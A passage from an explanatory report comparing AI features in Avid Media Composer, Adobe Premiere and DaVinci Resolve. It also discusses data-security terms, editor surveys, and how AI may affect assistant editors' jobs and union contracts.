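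Those defaults might not satisfy Netflix, which asks in its guidance that AI tools not store production data. A production working for Netflix would need to check its Google settings before sending footage through Ready to Play. It would also need to read the current terms, since Google can revise them.

The type of Google account affects which terms cover the footage. Google has warned users of its consumer Gemini app that human reviewers may read some conversations, and has told them not to enter confidential information. The companies' September plan to let editors use their existing Gemini accounts could therefore have worried a studio's security team. The Google Cloud account that Ready to Play requires should put the footage under Google's stricter business terms.

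A studio buys Content Core from Avid, which presumably has its own contract with Google, so Google's promise might apply to Avid and not directly to the studio. The studio's lawyers would need to check that Avid's contract includes the same ban on training and says when Avid and Google must delete proxies, descriptions and embeddings. A studio can't check Google's training data for its footage, so it has to rely on contracts and outside audits.

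The film industry has its own system for checking suppliers' security, the Motion Picture Association's Trusted Partner Network. Suppliers can complete a questionnaire or hire an accredited assessor to examine them against the association's guidelines. The network shares the results with studios, and each studio decides whether to accept the risk.

Avid mentioned no such assessment of Content Core or the Site Engine in its September releases. A studio would learn little from an assessment of Google's data centres alone about how Avid grants access to proxies or how a production company manages its passwords. Before uploading an unreleased film, a studio would want an assessment that covers Content Core and every place a proxy goes.

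## How Adobe Premiere and DaVinci Resolve use AI

Media Composer's two main rivals are Adobe's Premiere and DaVinci Resolve, from the Australian company Blackmagic Design. Both now have AI functions like the ones Avid is developing with Google, and the two companies released several of them before Avid released its own.

### Searching footage in Premiere

Premiere's Media Intelligence feature finds footage from a plain-language description. During public testing, the British trade magazine Broadcast reported that editors could search by object, person, location, camera angle, shooting date or camera type. At that stage the search worked only in English. Adobe released the feature in April 2025, a year before Content Core went on sale.

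The analysis runs on the editor's own computer. Adobe says it needs no internet connection and is faster than real time, so 100 hours of rushes would take less than 100 hours, though the computer might still have to run all weekend. Because no other company receives a copy of the footage, a studio with an unreleased film would have fewer contracts to check than with Content Core, which sends proxies to Google.

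Premiere searches the footage in a project, so a broadcaster looking for a speech from 2009 would first have to find the right files and import them. Content Core is more useful for that job because it searches all of a company's connected sites.

### Extending and generating clips in Premiere

In October 2024, Adobe began testing a Premiere feature that uses generative AI to lengthen a shot, according to Axios' *Adobe releases Firefly Video Model, adds AI tool to Premiere* (2024). In February 2025, PetaPixel's *Adobe's AI Video Model Launches, Available Through New Premium Firefly Video/Audio Plans* (2025) reported that the feature could add up to two seconds.

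Two seconds is 48 frames at 24 frames a second, and a one-second dissolve centred on a cut needs only 12 extra frames from each shot. If the camera operator stopped recording too soon, which is a common problem, the editor can generate the missing frames. Avid did not list this function in Ready to Play at launch.

Premiere's newer Generative Media Tool makes whole clips. It was in beta by July 2026, when Digital Production's *Adobe Premiere Beta Adds Generative Media Tool* (2026) advised editors to try it on a non-production project first. On 8 September, *Generate and create directly in your timeline with new AI-powered innovations* (Subramaniam, 2026) presented it as a new Premiere feature and marked only its soundscape and music functions as beta. Subramaniam runs product marketing for Adobe's creative software.

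In Premiere, the editor marks a gap on the timeline, describes the shot, and can supply frames from the surrounding footage as a visual guide. Premiere matches the model's options to the sequence's settings as closely as it can and puts the new clip in the gap. With Ready to Play, the editor puts the clip in the gap by hand.

Premiere editors can choose Adobe's Firefly models or models from Google, Kling, Runway and Luma. The Google models are from the Veo family, which Ready to Play also uses. Editors could generate Veo clips on their Premiere timelines two months before Avid released its extension. Google's agreement with Avid doesn't stop Google from supplying Adobe, a direct rival of Avid.

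According to Adobe's July *Generative Media Tool (beta) FAQ*, each generated clip carries an AI badge, and Premiere saves the prompt and reference frames so that the editor can return to them. The tool also shows how many credits a request will use before the editor submits it. Avid has not announced these features for Ready to Play.

The two companies bill differently. Premiere users pay for every model with Adobe credits and don't need an account with Google, but any contract they have with Google doesn't apply. A studio with negotiated Google Cloud terms might prefer Ready to Play, which uses the customer's account. In July, business customers also couldn't use some outside models in Premiere because Adobe was still reviewing them.

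Adobe calls Firefly commercially safe because it trained the models on licensed and public domain material. It leaves users to decide whether an outside model suits their project. So an editor who picks Veo in Premiere faces much the same copyright questions as one who uses it in Media Composer.

In *Adobe MAX 2026*, Beier (2026) says these clips are best used as placeholders, because clients can then discuss a scene's rhythm and scope before the expensive work begins. Beier's first impression of the beta audio tools was that they worked "remarkably well", especially the one that separates two people talking at once, but Beier still wanted a proper listening test on difficult location sound.

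Generative Remove, which is in beta, deletes unwanted objects such as boom microphones. According to Stout's *Adobe MAX 2026 Premiere updates*, the editor draws a mask around the object, tracks it through the shot and clicks a button. The mask marks the area to change, which gives the editor more control than a typed request alone. The tool may still alter other parts of the frame. Creative Bloq's *Adobe wants an AI agent to do your Premiere Pro editing* reports that it also removes the object's shadow.

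### Adobe's AI Assistant

On 18 June 2026, almost three months before Avid demonstrated Ready to Edit, Adobe (2026) announced that it was rolling out an agent in Premiere called AI Assistant. The agent can sort footage into bins, rename clips, detect slates and process transcripts. Adobe says it can also assemble a first cut or a stringout, which is a long sequence of usable material for the editor to watch. This goes further than the preparation Avid has shown, although Adobe's list of tasks doesn't include syncing.

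Users can save instructions as "skills", so an assistant editor on a series could describe the bin structure once and reuse it for every episode. Adobe doesn't let users connect their own model to the Assistant, and some of its tools send media to the cloud.

At its Adobe MAX conference in November, Adobe added functions that apply effects to every clip in a sequence, track a masked subject through a shot, and adjust colour and exposure across the sequence. Televisual's *Adobe turns Creative Cloud tools into agentic workflows* (2026) described the agent as "now available" in Premiere, but Stout listed it as a beta.

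Agents handled exact requests like these well in Zeng and Zhong's tests, but an exact request can still produce a bad result. Suppose an editor asks for one more stop of exposure throughout a scene, which doubles the brightness. A dark kitchen may look better while the sky outside the window turns solid white. The editor would have to check every shot, and perhaps ask for the change only in the kitchen shots.

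Undoing changes can also be awkward. ProVideo Coalition found that if an editor keeps working while the Assistant runs, both sets of changes go into the same undo history. An editor who trims a shot while the Assistant renames 200 clips might press undo and reverse a name instead of the trim. Waiting for the Assistant to finish would be safer, but it reduces the time saved.

Adobe also previewed a way for outside agents such as Claude and ChatGPT to edit Premiere projects. The feature uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. In Televisual's example, an agent takes a brief from Google Docs, works on the project and shares the result in the messaging app Slack.

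The agent changes the project files on the editor's computer, and the bins and sequences remain editable. But Claude and ChatGPT run on their makers' servers, so at least some project information, such as clip names or transcripts, would have to go to those servers. Stout reports that Adobe plans to release these connections in early 2027.

At about the same time, Adobe plans to start a beta of agents that run in the background during a long project. They could organise new footage, flag camera shake and remove duplicate clips. An assistant editor would want to know how the software distinguishes a duplicate from a second take, since two takes of a line can differ only in the performance.

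### DaVinci Resolve and outside assistants

Blackmagic had already automated some assembly work in Resolve 20, which it announced in April 2025. According to Engadget's *DaVinci Resolve 20's latest AI feature can create an entire timeline*, the software could build a timeline from a script and cut between cameras based on who was speaking. Resolve 20 could also extend a set or create a background from a text prompt. Avid added its own speaker-based cutting, Multicam Auto Cut, in September 2026.

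Resolve 21 added IntelliSearch, which finds people and objects, and SlateFinder, which looks for slates in the footage. The larger change came in September, when version 21.1 let editors connect outside assistants, including Claude, Claude Code and ChatGPT Codex, that can control parts of the program. YMCinema's *DaVinci Resolve 21.1 Lets ChatGPT and Claude Perform Editing Tasks* (2026) reported the change on 9 September, and Motion Media's *DaVinci Resolve 21.1 Adds AI Assistants, MCP Support, New Fusion Tools* says the update uses MCP. Blackmagic released this kind of connection months before Adobe plans to.

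The assistants can also write scripts, which are short programs that operate Resolve. Editors previously had to write these themselves or find someone who could. If a production has to deliver ten episodes in three formats each, an editor could ask the assistant for a script that opens each episode, applies the settings for each format, and adds all 30 jobs to the render queue.

If the assistant chose the wrong frame rate for one format, the script would repeat the mistake in ten of the 30 files. The editor should render a few seconds in each format before starting the whole batch.

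In *How AI assistants are speeding up post production* (Priestley, 2026), Simon Hall, a product lead for Resolve, presents the assistants as a way to speed up repetitive work while editors keep the creative decisions. Blackmagic goes further in its announcement, carried by av.technology, and suggests asking an assistant to remove unwanted clips or make a highlight edit from a long video, both of which involve deciding what to keep.

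Access through code should help with such requests. It helped in tests by Gupta and colleagues, though most attempts still failed. ProVideo Coalition noted in September that practical details of Blackmagic's version were still emerging.

Resolve 21.1 is free to download, but productions should be careful about upgrading in the middle of an edit. SAMDB's *Blackmagic Design Releases DaVinci Resolve 21* repeats Blackmagic's warning that version 20.3.2 can't open projects that have been opened in version 21. An editor who upgrades to try an assistant would need a backup of the project to return to the older version.

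### Other companies' AI tools inside Media Composer

Companies other than Google make panels that run inside Media Composer, so users don't have to wait for Google to supply every function. Avid demonstrated several of these panels at IBC a year before it showed Ready to Edit there (Avid, 2025).

Quickture transcribes footage and creates a sequence from a written request. A documentary editor might ask for a three-minute sequence about a factory's closure, using only the workers' interviews. This kind of editing is closer to "filling timelines" than anything Avid has shown in Ready to Edit.

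Flawless makes DeepEditor, which changes an actor's lip movements to match new dialogue. If a rewrite changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" after filming, the production could record the new word and alter the actor's mouth to fit. DeepEditor can also remove dialogue and help with translated versions. The production would need to consider the actor's consent, because the finished shot shows a performance the actor never gave on camera.

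Acclaim Audio's panel reduces noise, evens out volume and sets overall loudness. Loudness normalisation raises or lowers a whole clip by the same amount. European broadcasters commonly aim for −23 on the LUFS scale of perceived loudness, so a programme measured at −29 would need a 6-decibel increase. Levelling brings the quiet and loud passages within a clip closer in volume. The panel can also remove filler words such as "um", but if that shortens the clip, the speaker's head will jump at the cut unless the editor covers the cut with B-roll.

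Avid's releases don't make clear when customers could buy each of these panels. In April 2026, Avid was again promising to "preview" its latest integrations with all three companies. Outside suppliers also offer search. AIography, a newsletter by an editor with 40 years' experience, reported that month that Moments Lab had shown a conversational search panel for Media Composer and Resolve. The panel returns clips with exact start and end points.

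### Overnight rough cuts from Eddie AI

Eddie AI, an independent product, automates the whole process of turning a day's footage into a rough cut. Its third version launched on 15 April 2026, a day before Avid and Google announced their partnership. An assistant editor using its Night Shift service uploads the footage or texts a link to it at the end of a shooting day, and receives a rough cut by 8 a.m. Pacific time. If the same deadline applies everywhere, a crew in London would get it by 4 p.m. local time.

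According to AIography, the software syncs the cameras, logs the clips and separates interviews from B-roll. The newsletter estimates that this preparation normally takes an assistant two hours a day, and up to six on a bad day. Given a story outline, the software can also produce a documentary rough cut of up to 40 minutes. The Pro plan costs $200 a month, or $10 a day for a production that shoots 20 days a month.

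The newsletter says a person still has to check the result, but gives no error rates or comparison with a human editor's cut. It also says Eddie AI works with the three systems that every professional uses, but lists export options only for Premiere, Resolve and Apple's Final Cut Pro. A production that edits in Media Composer would need to find out how to transfer the sequence before relying on Eddie AI.

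### Where Avid is ahead and behind

The table compares the three companies' main AI functions in early December 2026.

| | Avid | Adobe | Blackmagic Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Plain-language search across a company's sites | Plain-language search within a project | Search for people and objects |
| Generation | New clips and altered versions of existing ones | New clips, longer shots, sound effects and music | Set extensions and backgrounds |
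| Agents | Ready to Edit syncs, transcribes and organises footage | AI Assistant organises footage, makes first cuts and adjusts colour | Outside assistants organise media, make highlight edits and render files |
| Where the models run | Google's cloud for search and generation; not stated for Ready to Edit | The editor's computer for search, the cloud for generation, and both for the Assistant | Mostly the editor's computer for built-in tools; the makers' servers for Claude and ChatGPT |
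| Who bills for AI use | Google for Ready to Play; Avid for Content Core | Adobe, through credits | Presumably the company that supplies the assistant |
| Release status | Search and generation released; Ready to Edit previewed | Search and video generation released; Assistant in beta at MAX | Built-in tools and assistant connections released |

Avid trailed Adobe in visual search, generated clips and an editing agent, and trailed Blackmagic in speaker-based cutting. Avid's older strength is working with dialogue. Its ScriptSync AI was matching takes to the lines of a script in 2023, two years before Blackmagic's Resolve 20 could build a timeline from a script.

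Content Core is the most distinctive part of Avid's offer because it combines company-wide search with rights information and staff permissions. That combination is more useful to broadcasters and studios with large archives than to a freelance editor. Ready to Play is less unusual, since Premiere also offers Veo, but it uses the customer's own Google account, which could matter to a studio's lawyers.

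Avid may not lose many customers in the middle of a production by being a few months late, since an editor halfway through a series is unlikely to change programs for a search panel. A small company choosing a system for its next documentary has more freedom, and it can already try Adobe's agent or connect Claude to Resolve.

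## What editors want from AI and what may happen to their jobs

Avid and its rivals are building tools to sort footage, generate shots and assemble cuts, but editors want some of these more than others. In a survey that Avid publicised in November 2026, most editors said they already used AI, mainly to transcribe speech and clean up sound. Very few were interested in having it assemble a cut.

### Avid's survey of 120 editors

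Avid surveyed 120 editors in partnership with American Cinema Editors (ACE), an honorary society separate from the editors' union. Stout reported that Avid sent out some of the results with its announcement of Ready to Play. *好萊塢剪輯師近八成已導入 AI 自動聽打與降噪成主力工具* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news story compiled from foreign coverage, includes more of the figures.

| Answer | Share | Editors out of 120 | Margin of error |
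|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in post-production | 77.5% | 93 | ±7 points |
| Use it to transcribe speech | 60% | 72 | ±9 points |
| Use it to clean up audio | 55% | 66 | ±9 points |
| Use it to find shots | 39.2% | 47 | ±9 points |
| Are interested in AI that assembles shots or makes a rough cut | 7.5% | 9 | ±5 points |

The head counts are correct only if each percentage refers to the whole sample. That seems to be the case, because 47 out of 120 is 39.2%, and no whole number of the 93 AI users gives that percentage.

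The margin of error shows how far chance alone might move a result. For the 60% who transcribe speech with AI, it is:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 120) = 0.088, or about 9 percentage points

If Avid had repeatedly drawn random samples of 120 editors, about 95% of the samples would have come within 9 percentage points of the true share. The six-person gap between transcription and audio cleaning could therefore easily be due to chance. The gap between transcription and rough cuts is 63 people, far too large for chance to explain.

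However, neither Stout nor 林 describes a random sample, and the formula can't correct for who chose to answer. If Avid had invited every ACE member, and those who used AI were twice as likely to reply, a true share of 63% would have produced the reported 77.5%. ACE also tends to admit established editors, so readers can probably learn little from the survey about assistant editors, whose work the new tools affect most.

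Another figure given for the share of editors using AI is 79%, which would be 95 of the 120 editors instead of 93. It may come from a different survey. In September, Avid and Google cited a survey of Avid's customers, whereas 林 describes the 120 as members of ACE. Many people belong to both groups, so the two descriptions could also refer to the same editors.

Avid's most impressive number is 98%, the share of editors using AI daily or weekly who agreed that it is most valuable when it enhances creative intent. Stout objected to the exclusion of less frequent users, saying their answers would have been more interesting. The statement is also hard to disagree with, since few editors would want AI to interfere with their intentions.

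Avid's other figures for frequent users have the same problem. Of this group, 76% said that AI had helped them work faster, and more than 80% wanted AI built into the tools they already use. The reports don't give the size of the group, but the rounded percentages imply that it had between 41 and 93 people. The 76% would then be between 31 and 71 editors, or 26% to 59% of everyone Avid asked. People who find a tool slow also tend to stop using it, which would raise the percentage among those who remain.

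The survey results support some of Avid's products more than others. Transcription is the most popular use, and Avid has sold it since 2023. Nearly two in five editors already use AI to find shots, which Content Core does for a whole company. Ready to Edit also fits the results, as long as it is limited to preparation. But only nine editors were interested in assembly, which suggests little demand for the timeline-filling agent that Google's Anil Jain described in April. Neither report gives a figure for generating clips, the main function of Ready to Play.

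Concerns about ethics, copyright and data security accounted for about half of the resistance to using AI, according to 林. These are partly for studios to settle, since an editor can't decide alone whether to send an unreleased film to Google's servers.

### What documentary filmmakers told their own association

The International Documentary Association, which doesn't sell editing software, has also surveyed filmmakers. Its *Filmmaker Survey Generative AI and Documentary Film* (2025) gives preliminary findings on what they intended to do with generative AI.

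| Task | Answer |
|---|---|
| Writing proposals or applications | 64% prefer to use it |
| Researching a topic | 64% prefer to use it |
| Visualising scenes before filming | 47% prefer to use it |
| Composing the score | 79% don't intend to use it |
| Writing the script | 66% don't intend to use it |
| Recording narration | 64% don't intend to use it |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Avid's. The association asked about generative AI, while Avid's survey would count an editor who used an AI tool to remove hum from an interview as an AI user. The filmmakers were also describing what they intended to do, and they may direct or produce without editing.

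Still, both groups accepted AI help with paperwork, research and technical chores, and mostly refused it for work that shapes what the audience sees and hears. Avid's 7.5% is easier to believe because a survey that wasn't run to promote a product found the same pattern. The filmmakers' interest in visualising scenes also suggests some demand for Create Video, which Avid recommends for that purpose.

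In response, the association changed its question about a film's rough cut or current sample, which now asks filmmakers to disclose any AI-generated elements. An editor who adds a generated street scene to a sample reel would need to keep track of which shot it was.

### Who gets the time that AI saves

Avid and Google both say their tools give editors more time for creative work. In Avid and Google Cloud's April release, Jain spoke of letting editors "focus on storytelling instead of infrastructure". Creamer reported that Kenna Hilburn, Avid's chief product officer, told the trade press in November that AI would let editors concentrate on "telling great stories".

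Google Cloud makes a different case to the people who pay for the software. Its media strategist, Lai (2026), published *The Real AI Revolution in Hollywood Isn't on Screen* on 11 September, the day of the joint release, for executives deciding where to invest in AI. Lai began with rising production costs and flat subscriber numbers, and argued that AI's most immediate financial effect is behind the camera. Lai saw the larger opportunity in using agents to connect the separate systems that media companies have collected through decades of mergers.

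Lai also says AI should speed up workflows and leave creative vision to people, so the column doesn't contradict Jain. But to profit from faster work, a studio has to hire people for less time or make more with the same staff.

Editors may have little say in whether they adopt AI. Molly Shock, an Emmy-nominated editor whose comments 林 relays, said that colleagues were accepting it partly because work in Hollywood was scarce and they had to adapt or be left behind. Shock saw benefits, such as software that recognises people in the footage and finds shots quickly, which leaves more time to polish the edit. But Shock wanted editors to help write the rules for AI, so that studios don't treat editors as software operators.

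An editor who likes a transcription tool and an editor who is afraid of looking out of date would therefore both count as users in the 77.5% figure. Chuck Parker, chief executive of the post-production technology company Sohonet, described the commercial pressure bluntly at the NAB Show in April. *NAB Show Signals a "Maturity" in AI* (Giardina, 2026), an article in ACE's magazine, quotes him as saying that anyone who denies using AI is lying or "about to go out of business".

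AI can also make more work for editors. Kevin Tent, an experienced feature editor, told the NAB audience that he was a fan of DeepEditor, which changes an actor's lip movements to match a different line. It gives comedy editors many more jokes to try, and Tent expected it to create "a lot of more work for editors", which he didn't mind. The editors who tested Cornell's Micro-Edits tool used the effort they saved to try more versions. Whether this protects jobs depends on whether producers will pay for the extra versions.

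At the same event, Avid's Michael Krulik distinguished "assistive" AI, which supports editors, from generative AI. But he was introducing DeepEditor, which is also generative by the usual definition because it creates mouth movements that no camera filmed. Avid had also announced its generative AI partnership with Google only days before. Whether a tool is generative is a poor guide to its effect on jobs. A generated placeholder that replaces a black screen may take no work from anyone, while ordinary transcription software can eliminate a transcriber's whole job.

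### How assistant editors learn and earn

The Motion Picture Editors Guild, the union for picture and sound editors and their assistants, has studied the risk from AI job by job. Its Emerging Technology Committee, formed in 2022, gave members its first full report in 2023. *Facing the Future*, an article in the Guild's magazine by Catoline, an editor who sits on the Guild's board, describes the findings. The outlook was worst for loggers and transcribers, because AI could already do many of their duties, though not perfectly. The committee also judged dialogue editors to be at high risk, since software can now rescue recordings that once needed careful repair.

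It considered picture editors safer. Much of their job is dealing with directors, producers and executives, and interpreting vague notes such as "this scene feels slow." Harry Miller, the committee's co-chair and an editor for more than 30 years, argued that a computer won't know which performance a director likes or hates.

Assistants fall in between. According to Catoline, AI may take over matching footage to the script, making stringouts and preparing material for the sound department. McKinsey's *Lights, camera, algorithm* says logging "can almost certainly be automated", using the example of a crew that returns from a day's shooting with 100 hours of footage. That would take ten cameras running for ten hours each, so most productions have less footage to log.

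Many assistants also earn a living from these chores while they learn. Someone who logs the rushes sees every take and later sees which one the editor chose. After a few hundred scenes, the assistant starts to guess the editor's choice and notices when the guess is wrong. Few film schools can offer that much practice with professional footage.

Assistant editors skip most of the viewing when software logs the footage. If a documentary has 100 hours of rushes in 600 clips, an assistant editor logging it by hand watches up to 100 hours. If software does the logging and the assistant checks ten seconds of each clip, that falls to 100 minutes. This may be enough to catch a wrong label, but not to learn how an interviewee's story changed over three days.

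An essay published by the International Documentary Association argues that documentary makers find a film's themes by immersing themselves in the footage, and that the link between two unrelated moments often drives the whole process. If AI summarises and groups the clips first, the editor starts with footage already sorted into categories that may rest on stereotypes. The essay warns that this narrows the range of stories that seem possible before the editor has watched anything.

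Editors can ignore the summaries and watch the rushes anyway. They probably will on a feature with a generous schedule, but this is less likely on a low-budget series where the producer bought the software to shorten the schedule.

Automation may not harm assistants' training, because some of the work it would take over teaches them little. Lining up 40 clips with their sound, for example, is mostly a technical skill, and software already does much of it. An assistant who finishes syncing by ten in the morning could cut a scene and get the editor's comments, which is better training than another hour of renaming clips. Catoline also acknowledges that automation could give assistants more creative work alongside their editors.

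When editing moved from film to computers in the 1990s, assistants no longer had to file and splice physical film. But productions also began shooting much more footage each day, so assistants spent the time they saved on other chores. Catoline expects AI to bring assistants new duties too, such as managing huge amounts of metadata.

The main weakness in the optimistic replies is that someone has to pay for the training. Most assistants move from one production to the next, so a producer who pays an assistant to practise cutting scenes may be training an editor for whoever hires that person five years later. Logging and syncing avoided this problem because the production needed the work done anyway.

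The effect on pay could vary between productions. AIography estimates that an assistant spends about two hours a day on preparation, or a fifth of a ten-hour day. If software did all of that work, a series with five assistants could manage with four. A documentary with one assistant would still need someone for the remaining work, so it might give the assistant other duties or hire one for fewer weeks. The second assistant's job, usually an entry-level position, is the easiest to cut.

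### Separating AI from the fall in production

Official statistics are too broad to show any of this yet. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 28,860 film and video editors in May 2024, with median pay of $70,980 a year, according to Singulariki's *Avid Technology audio visual editing software*. The count includes people who edit advertisements and corporate videos, excludes the self-employed, and does not list assistants separately. It also predates every product in the Avid and Google partnership, so it is only a baseline.

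Singulariki also places the five occupations that use Avid's software at the 62nd percentile for exposure to AI, which it calls moderate. That figure is of limited use to editors, who make up only about one in eight of the 232,720 workers in those occupations. Most of the rest direct or manage media. And exposure measures how many tasks AI could attempt, not how many jobs will disappear.

Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) is more optimistic. It compared two sets of US job advertisements six months apart and surveyed 1,433 people who do creative work. Advertisements for creative professionals increased and mentioned AI skills more explicitly, and Adobe concluded that AI was redistributing work, not replacing workers. But six months is too short to rule out ordinary seasonal hiring, and the category is much wider than film editing, where people often find work through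 contacts instead of advertisements. Adobe also sells AI tools to the people it studied.

Many editors have lost work. The main cause so far is probably that studios are making less, at least in Los Angeles. FilmLA, which issues the area's filming permits, counted about 36,800 days of location shooting in 2022, 24,900 in 2023, 23,500 in 2024 and 19,700 in 2025, a drop of 46% in three years.

The largest drop came in 2023, when writers and actors were on strike for much of the year. Streaming companies had also begun to cut their spending after years of rapid expansion. Video generators were still too crude for professional use, and Avid released its first AI transcription tools only that August. Catoline reports that the Guild's committee similarly thinks its members' lost work may have more to do with the industry's consolidation than with AI.

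Shooting days are an imperfect guide to editing jobs. A series that moves from Los Angeles to London may still be edited in Los Angeles, and FilmLA's figures don't cover work on studio stages. Even so, editors have less work when fewer productions are shot, whatever software is available.

AI could still make the losses worse, but job totals alone wouldn't reveal its share. Suppose a city has ten productions with three assistants each. If production falls to seven, nine of the 30 jobs disappear. If AI then lets each production manage with two assistants, seven more go, leaving 14. National statistics would show only the fall from 30 to 14. Separating the causes would require counting assistants per production, or weeks of assistant work per hour of finished television. The Guild and the studios' payroll companies are well placed to do this.

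Such a count would also help when production recovers. If the assistants' jobs don't return with the programmes, a shortage of productions will no longer explain the loss of those jobs. Parker told Giardina that he expects growth in video from online creators and small AI studios, despite what she calls the gloomy state of post-production in Los Angeles.

### What the Guild's contract covers

The Editors Guild is Local 700 of IATSE, the union for most behind-the-camera workers in American film and television. Many of its members work under IATSE's Basic Agreement with the major studios. Members ratified the current version in July 2024, and it runs until 31 July 2027.

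The agreement allows studios to use AI, but they can't require employees to write prompts in a way that displaces someone the contract covers. An assistant editor could, for example, object to an order to set up an agent that would do a colleague's job. The clause may be less useful if a producer hires one fewer assistant for the next series, because the union would have to show that the prompts displaced someone.

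The Guild's committee helped win another term that protects members from legal claims. Asher Pink, the committee's co-chair, told Catoline that it stops members from becoming "the fall guy" for reckless use of new technology, provided they follow the studio's policies. If a studio approves Ready to Play and a generated shot copies another film, the editor who typed the prompt shouldn't be liable. An editor who used a personal account against the studio's rules might not be protected. The clause could matter a good deal because Avid tells customers to check the rights to each output themselves.

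The other Hollywood unions began negotiating first. The contracts that writers, actors and directors signed in 2023 were due to expire in May and June 2026, and in April Giardina described AI as a central issue in labour negotiations. Studios often offer one union terms similar to those agreed with another, so these talks could influence what editors get. IATSE's last round of talks began in March 2024, about five months before its contract expired. On the same timetable, the next would start in early 2027, when assistant editors may have had a few months' experience with the new tools.

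Guillaume Aubuchon, a vice president of product management at Avid, told Giardina that the company doesn't want AI to replace jobs and is discussing with the Guild which uses of AI are acceptable. These talks may affect how Avid designs its products, but Avid doesn't employ the assistants on a television series, so it can't promise that a studio will keep them.

In August 2026, a group of filmmakers, studio executives and technologists published its own proposal, which asks Hollywood to stop treating all AI as the same thing. It suggests the term "Human Generative Workflows" for uses in which generative technology stays under detailed human creative control. Rushfield (2026) reports in *First Look* that the producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, had been organising the group's private meetings since November 2023. Rushfield attended them, as did Mira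 Lane, Google's vice president of technology and society.

Some of the tools in Media Composer would be hard to classify. An editor using Create Video writes the prompt and decides whether to keep the clip, but the model determines visual details, such as the shape of each cloud. A director might consider that detailed control for a four-second placeholder but not for a finished scene.

This distinction may not help assistants much. Syncing and logging don't usually involve generating images, and an editor can keep full creative control of a film while software does both tasks. A studio could therefore follow the framework on every production and still stop hiring second assistants.
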